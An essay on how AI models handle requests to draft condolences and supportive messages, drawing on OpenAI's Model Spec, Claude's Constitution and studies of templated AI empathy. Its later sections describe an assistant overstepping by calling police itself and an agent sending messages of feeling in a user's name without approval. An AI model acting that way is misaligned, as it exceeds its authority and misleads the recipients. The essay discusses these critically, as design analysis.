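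The rule is less clear about omissions. OpenAI counts it as lying to withhold information that would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth". The man already knows that an AI wrote the text. His friend doesn't, but this definition mentions only the user, and none of the rule's examples involves a message that someone will send as their own. So the rule seems to allow a draft that doesn't mention AI.

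The Model Spec also gives third parties a modest role elsewhere. The assistant should consider their likely preferences when interpreting an instruction. It may push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, but it should respect the user's final decision and must not try to enforce morality. The friend's interests can therefore affect how the assistant fills the gaps in a vague request, but they rarely justify refusing a clear one. The exceptions come from fixed rules, such as the one against helping with illicit behaviour.

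In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for a husband, and the assistant is supposed to ask about the tone and about special memories or qualities. OpenAI marks a finished but generic card as a violation because it "would not really advance the conversation". That reason concerns the sender, but the questions would also benefit the husband, since his card would contain something his spouse remembered.

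These details come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI updated that December and again in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenage users, false premises and the assistant's own limits, and mention small edits without describing them. None of the listed changes concerns misleading third parties.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. One relevant idea is the "performative assertion", Anthropic's term for what someone says while arguing as devil's advocate or playing a character. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the commentator thezvi, lists performative assertions among the cases in which saying something false isn't dishonest.

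When Claude writes "I loved your mum's cooking" in the man's name, this looks like a performative assertion, because Claude isn't claiming to have eaten any. But unlike an actor's audience, the man's friend doesn't know there is a script. Calling the message performative can show that Claude didn't lie to the man, but not that it was right to help him mislead his friend.

Published rules also state only how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how well they follow it. Testers could learn how assistants handle messages of comfort by sending them pairs of requests that are identical except that in one, the sender admits that a claim in the message is false.

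### Six possible responses

| Response | Reason for it | Reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message without comment | The sender quickly gets what they asked for | The draft may be generic, and the sender may hardly think about the recipient |
| Ask for details only the sender knows | The message can include something true about the relationship | Questions are a burden to someone who is upset or in a hurry |
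| Suggest changes to the sender's own draft | The sender has to decide what to say | It doesn't help someone who can't get started |
| Mention disclosure | The sender may not have considered it | On a routine request, it can sound like an accusation |
| Decline one part | The sender still gets help, without a harmful falsehood | The sender can type the missing sentence in |
| Decline altogether | Some messages, such as vows, may need to be a person's own work | The sender may send nothing, or use another assistant |

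An assistant can combine several of these. OpenAI generally wants it to attempt the task and say what extra information would help, unless a wrong guess would do serious harm. For a condolence, it could write a short draft and then ask a question.

### The usual shape of AI sympathy

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to ask for details. It sorts the phrases in supportive replies into ten "tactics", including paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice and sharing a similar experience. Its first study compared 303 replies by three AI models with 290 by people with a background in psychology, all answering the same 101 Reddit posts. Raters found the models' replies more empathic, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20 against 3.71 for the human replies.

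The researchers turned each reply into a sequence of tactics and looked for patterns. Most of the AI replies contained this one:

1. An expression of emotion, which is optional.
2. Paraphrasing and validation, in any order and as often as needed.
3. Another expression of emotion or some praise for the person's strength, also optional.
4. Advice, information and more paraphrasing, in any order.

Such messages sound familiar, as in this invented condolence: "I'm so sorry. Losing your mother after such a long illness must be exhausting, and it's completely normal to feel numb. You've been so strong. Be gentle with yourself this week."

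The pattern matched 88% to 92% of each model's replies, compared with 61% of the human ones. A longer template matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies and covered most of the text in them. In a sample the researchers hadn't used to find the template, it matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies.

The omissions in the AI replies matter more for a condolence. In the first study, none of the AI replies shared a personal experience, while 17.2% of the human replies did. In the second, Gueorguieva and colleagues used highly rated Reddit comments as the human replies, and 68.2% of those shared one. The models in the first study also rarely asked a question or offered help.

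A model that replies as itself has no personal experience to share, so it is honest to leave that out. A draft in the man's name could include a real memory, a question about the funeral or an offer to drive someone there, but the assistant needs him to supply the details. If he asks for something "more personal" without giving any, the assistant might invent them, much as HAILEY's suggestions assumed a shared experience.

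The study is limited evidence about how today's assistants draft messages to friends. Its newest models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the models were replying to strangers' posts. A template isn't necessarily bad, since raters liked the results, the invented condolence would probably comfort a friend, and human condolences are often formulaic too.

### Questions compared with suggested wording

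Asking questions also has drawbacks. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people write either a gratitude letter to someone or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. They randomly assigned each person one of two kinds of help from GPT-4o. Some got open questions, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. Others got suggested text that they could accept with a key press. One participant had begun a letter to "Baba" and stopped partway through the first sentence, and the system offered to finish it with thanks for Baba's constant support.

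Well-being improved on most measures in all four groups, but everyone had AI help, so the experiment can't show whether the AI contributed. People who got suggested text had larger gains in positive feelings and found the system easier to use, although some said the suggestions interrupted them. People who got questions felt more strongly that the writing was their own.

Among people offered text, those who accepted more of it had a better experience but felt less ownership and control. They chose how much to accept, so people who were less invested in their letter may simply have accepted more.

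Bui and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people disclosed about themselves when they got questions rather than inline suggestions, which counts against the idea that questions draw out more personal writing. Neither group could ask for a finished letter, so the experiment can't show how either kind of help compares with an assistant that writes the whole message. Even inline suggestions leave much of the writing to the person. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they requested from GPT-3 but still wrote 72.6% of the final text.

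The two systems also differed in timing. Suggested text appeared after about one second without typing, while questions appeared after 20 seconds, and some people overlooked the questions. The researchers studied writers, so the results can't show which letters a recipient would prefer. The sender's mood is a minor concern in a condolence. Their sense of ownership is more important, because a sender who doesn't feel that the words are theirs may regret sending them.

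### Paternalism and the recipient's interest

An assistant that asks questions or brings up disclosure can be accused of treating an adult like a child. The man has known his friend for years, while the assistant has only two sentences of context and can't tell whether he plans to explain everything in person. OpenAI takes a similar view of moralising. One of its examples says an assistant is wrong to emphasise ethical concerns when a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan. A lecture on sincerity would be even harder to justify when the request is for a condolence text.

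Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. An assistant that leaves a false claim out of a message is protecting the recipient, who isn't in the conversation and can't object. The charge of paternalism fits better when an assistant withholds a draft because the sender would grow by writing alone. That might be true, but whether to write alone is the sender's decision.

How much the assistant should do for the recipient depends on what the recipient could lose. By the previous section's reasoning, the assistant has little reason to raise disclosure with the man, but much more reason to raise it with a volunteer on a service that promises human replies.

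The number of people who would see a disclosure reminder they don't need also matters. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a message of comfort, and 30 of them volunteer on services that promise human replies. A reminder on every draft would reach those 30, but it would also be shown unnecessarily to the other 970, including people with dyslexia who only wanted their spelling fixed. People soon learn to skip a notice they see every time. If the assistant gives the reminder only when a request mentions such a service, it will miss volunteers who don't say where they are posting, but the people who see it will have a reason to read it.

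### A condolence to a close friend

Suppose the man tells the assistant that his friend Daniel's mother died on Sunday, that the funeral is on Friday, and that he wants a short text. A good reply would be:

> "Daniel, I'm so sorry about your mum. I'll be thinking of you on Friday. You don't have to answer this."
>
> If you knew her, you could add something you remember about her. You could also offer something definite, like a lift on Friday, if you're able to. I've left those out because I'd only be guessing.

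The draft uses what the man supplied and includes one promise, which he can keep. It doesn't explain Daniel's grief to him or tell him to rest. The man can send it immediately if he's in a hurry, and the note underneath points to what only he can add.

In the Valentine's Day example, the assistant asks for details before writing anything. That makes sense for a card to a husband, and even more sense for a eulogy, since little is worth drafting without the speaker's memories. A text on the day of a death is more urgent, and a plain sentence is acceptable.

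The evidence doesn't clearly favour such a short draft. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the AI replies that raters found very empathic averaged between 147 and 234 words, and a long message might feel more generous. But those replies went to strangers who had asked for support, whereas Daniel already has other evidence that the man cares. If the man wants a longer message, the assistant should ask him for a memory before adding more sympathy.

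The assistant gives the man the draft without advice about disclosure. If he asks whether he should tell Daniel about the AI, the assistant can say that he doesn't need to bring it up this week but should be truthful if Daniel asks.

### A volunteer on a service that promises human replies

A volunteer pastes in a post from a student who is failing a course and asks for a reply. The volunteer mentions that the service promises answers from real people. Here the assistant should help the volunteer answer the student without writing the answer:

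> They mention twice that nobody at home has noticed, so I'd start there and leave study tips for later. What would you want to say to them about it? You can write it however it comes out, and I'll help you make it clearer. Your service promises replies from people, so I'd check that it allows AI help. If you use mine, the person you're writing to should know.

When a volunteer asks an AI assistant to write a supportive reply to a student, the assistant should get the volunteer to think about the student before it offers any wording. It should also raise disclosure while the volunteer can still decide not to use the AI. If the volunteer is still stuck, the assistant could offer an opening sentence to build on. If the service allows AI drafts with a clear notice, the assistant can write one and include the notice. If the service bans AI drafts, the assistant should decline to write the reply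 but can still discuss what the student might need.

The main objection is that the student may be waiting for an answer, and a nervous volunteer who gets questions instead of a draft might close the window. Some PeerPen users seldom replied to posts because they were afraid of getting it wrong. If the only alternative were silence, an AI draft might well be better. But the assistant can't tell whether anyone else would have answered, and an opening sentence should be enough to get many volunteers started.

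This goes further than OpenAI's Model Spec requires, since the volunteer made a clear request and the spec contains no general duty to protect another service's promise. If the service provides the assistant itself, its instructions outrank the volunteer's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the assistant to give algebra students hints but not solutions, and the assistant follows that instruction even when a student demands the full answer. A peer-support service could similarly limit its assistant to questions and revisions.

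### A bereavement that never happened

A woman wants to write to her colleague Priya, whose father has just died. She tells the assistant that her own father is alive, but asks it to write that she lost him last year so that Priya will feel less alone. The assistant should decline that part and write the rest:

> "Priya, I'm so sorry about your father. I haven't been through this, so I won't pretend to know how it feels. I can cover some of your work this week if that would help." I left out the line about losing your own dad because Priya might ask how you coped and rely on what you tell her. You may want to change the offer at the end to something you can do.

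OpenAI's honesty rule probably doesn't require this refusal, because the woman has explicitly asked for the false claim. But OpenAI warns that using its models' output to mislead others may break its usage policies. That makes the user responsible for the deception, but that isn't a good reason for the assistant to write the lie.

The case for declining is that Priya would act on the lie. She might confide in the woman because she believes they share an experience, or compare her own grief to a recovery that never happened. The lie is also unnecessary, because the woman can show she cares without it. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the assistant refuses to help with the signature but offers other ways to get the claim through.

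The woman can type the sentence herself, so the refusal may prevent very little. But it delays her by only a few seconds, and it gives her a reason to reconsider. It also means the assistant won't supply the convincing details, such as a hospital ward or a first anniversary, that she would need to keep the story going.

If she hadn't admitted that her father was alive, the assistant should have believed her. Most people who mention a dead parent have lost one, and it would be cruel to ask them for proof. OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume good intentions. This safeguard therefore works only when senders are honest with the assistant.

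The purpose of the message matters too. The assistant can invent a father's death for a character in a short story. But if the woman wanted to invent a death to collect donations, that would be fraud, and the assistant should decline altogether.

### When the recipient may be suicidal

Suppose the sender says that a friend has written "everyone would be better off without me" and asks for something comforting to send back. The assistant should help the sender find out how much danger the friend is in before it writes a polished reply. If the danger may be immediate, the assistant should tell the sender to call emergency services or a crisis line and, if possible, to phone the friend or go to them.

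The assistant shouldn't refuse to help with the wording, because the sender may be frightened and have no idea what to write. But the draft should be short and direct:

> "I'm really worried about you. Are you thinking about killing yourself? I'm calling you now."

The last sentence belongs in the message only if the sender is about to call. "I'm here any time" is common in messages of comfort, but it could do real harm if the friend writes at three in the morning and nobody answers.

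OpenAI's guidance on self-harm is mainly about risks to the user, but a separate fixed rule requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, and that rule reasonably covers the friend too. OpenAI also tells the assistant not to give a distressed user unrealistic reassurance or pretend to know what they are going through. Drafts for someone else should follow the same advice. For example, "You're going to get through this" fits the template, but the sender can't know that it's true.

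The assistant shouldn't contact the friend or the police itself, but it can tell the user whom to call. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user reports someone hanging around outside the house, and the assistant oversteps by announcing that it's calling the police.

A volunteer on a support platform should also alert a moderator and follow the service's crisis procedure. Many of these volunteers are teenagers. OpenAI's principles for users under 18 encourage involving a parent or another trusted adult when there is a credible risk, which is good advice for a 15-year-old supporting a stranger whose life may be in danger.

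Getting help quickly matters more here than disclosure. The sender should still use their own words as much as possible, because someone who already feels like a burden may take an AI-written reply as confirmation that they are one.

### When an agent sends messages by itself

In all these cases, a person reads the message before it goes out. An AI agent with access to someone's messages could skip that step. OpenAI treats sending an email as a side effect, meaning an outside consequence that the assistant should limit and, where possible, be able to reverse. A condolence can't be taken back once the friend has read it. OpenAI also warns about mistakes such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse.

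OpenAI requires the user and the agent to agree on what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. An agent helping someone through a difficult situation with a peer must never message that peer on its own initiative. The agent may not use deception unless the user or the company behind the product has explicitly authorised it.

A user could authorize an agent in advance to send condolences to any friend who reports a death. Even with clear instructions, the messages would be false. Suppose the user is on a plane when his friend Daniel writes that his mother has died, and the agent replies "I'm heartbroken for you" in the user's name. The user doesn't yet know about the death. He would have made the words his own by approving a draft, but nobody approved this one.

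The agent would also have to handle the reply. If Daniel writes back "Can you come over tonight?", the agent must keep pretending to be the man and either make a promise on his behalf or put Daniel off. Either answer makes the eventual explanation harder.

A better default is for the agent to hold any message of comfort until the user has read it, and to alert the user at once. If silence would be hurtful or confusing, it could send a notice that makes no claim about anyone's feelings:

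> This is an automatic reply from Sam's AI assistant. Sam is on a flight until 6 pm and hasn't seen your message. I've marked it as urgent.

Asking for approval doesn't guarantee that the user reads the message. OpenAI warns that too many trivial confirmations can train people to approve everything automatically. A user who has just approved twelve calendar changes may approve a condolence without reading it. The agent should handle routine confirmations separately, show the friend's original message above the draft, and leave the draft blank if the user prefers to write it.

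If the incoming message suggests that the friend may be suicidal, the agent should act before the flight lands. It should tell the friend that it is an AI and that no person, including Sam, has read the message yet. It should also give the friend a crisis number and try to reach anyone Sam has named for emergencies.
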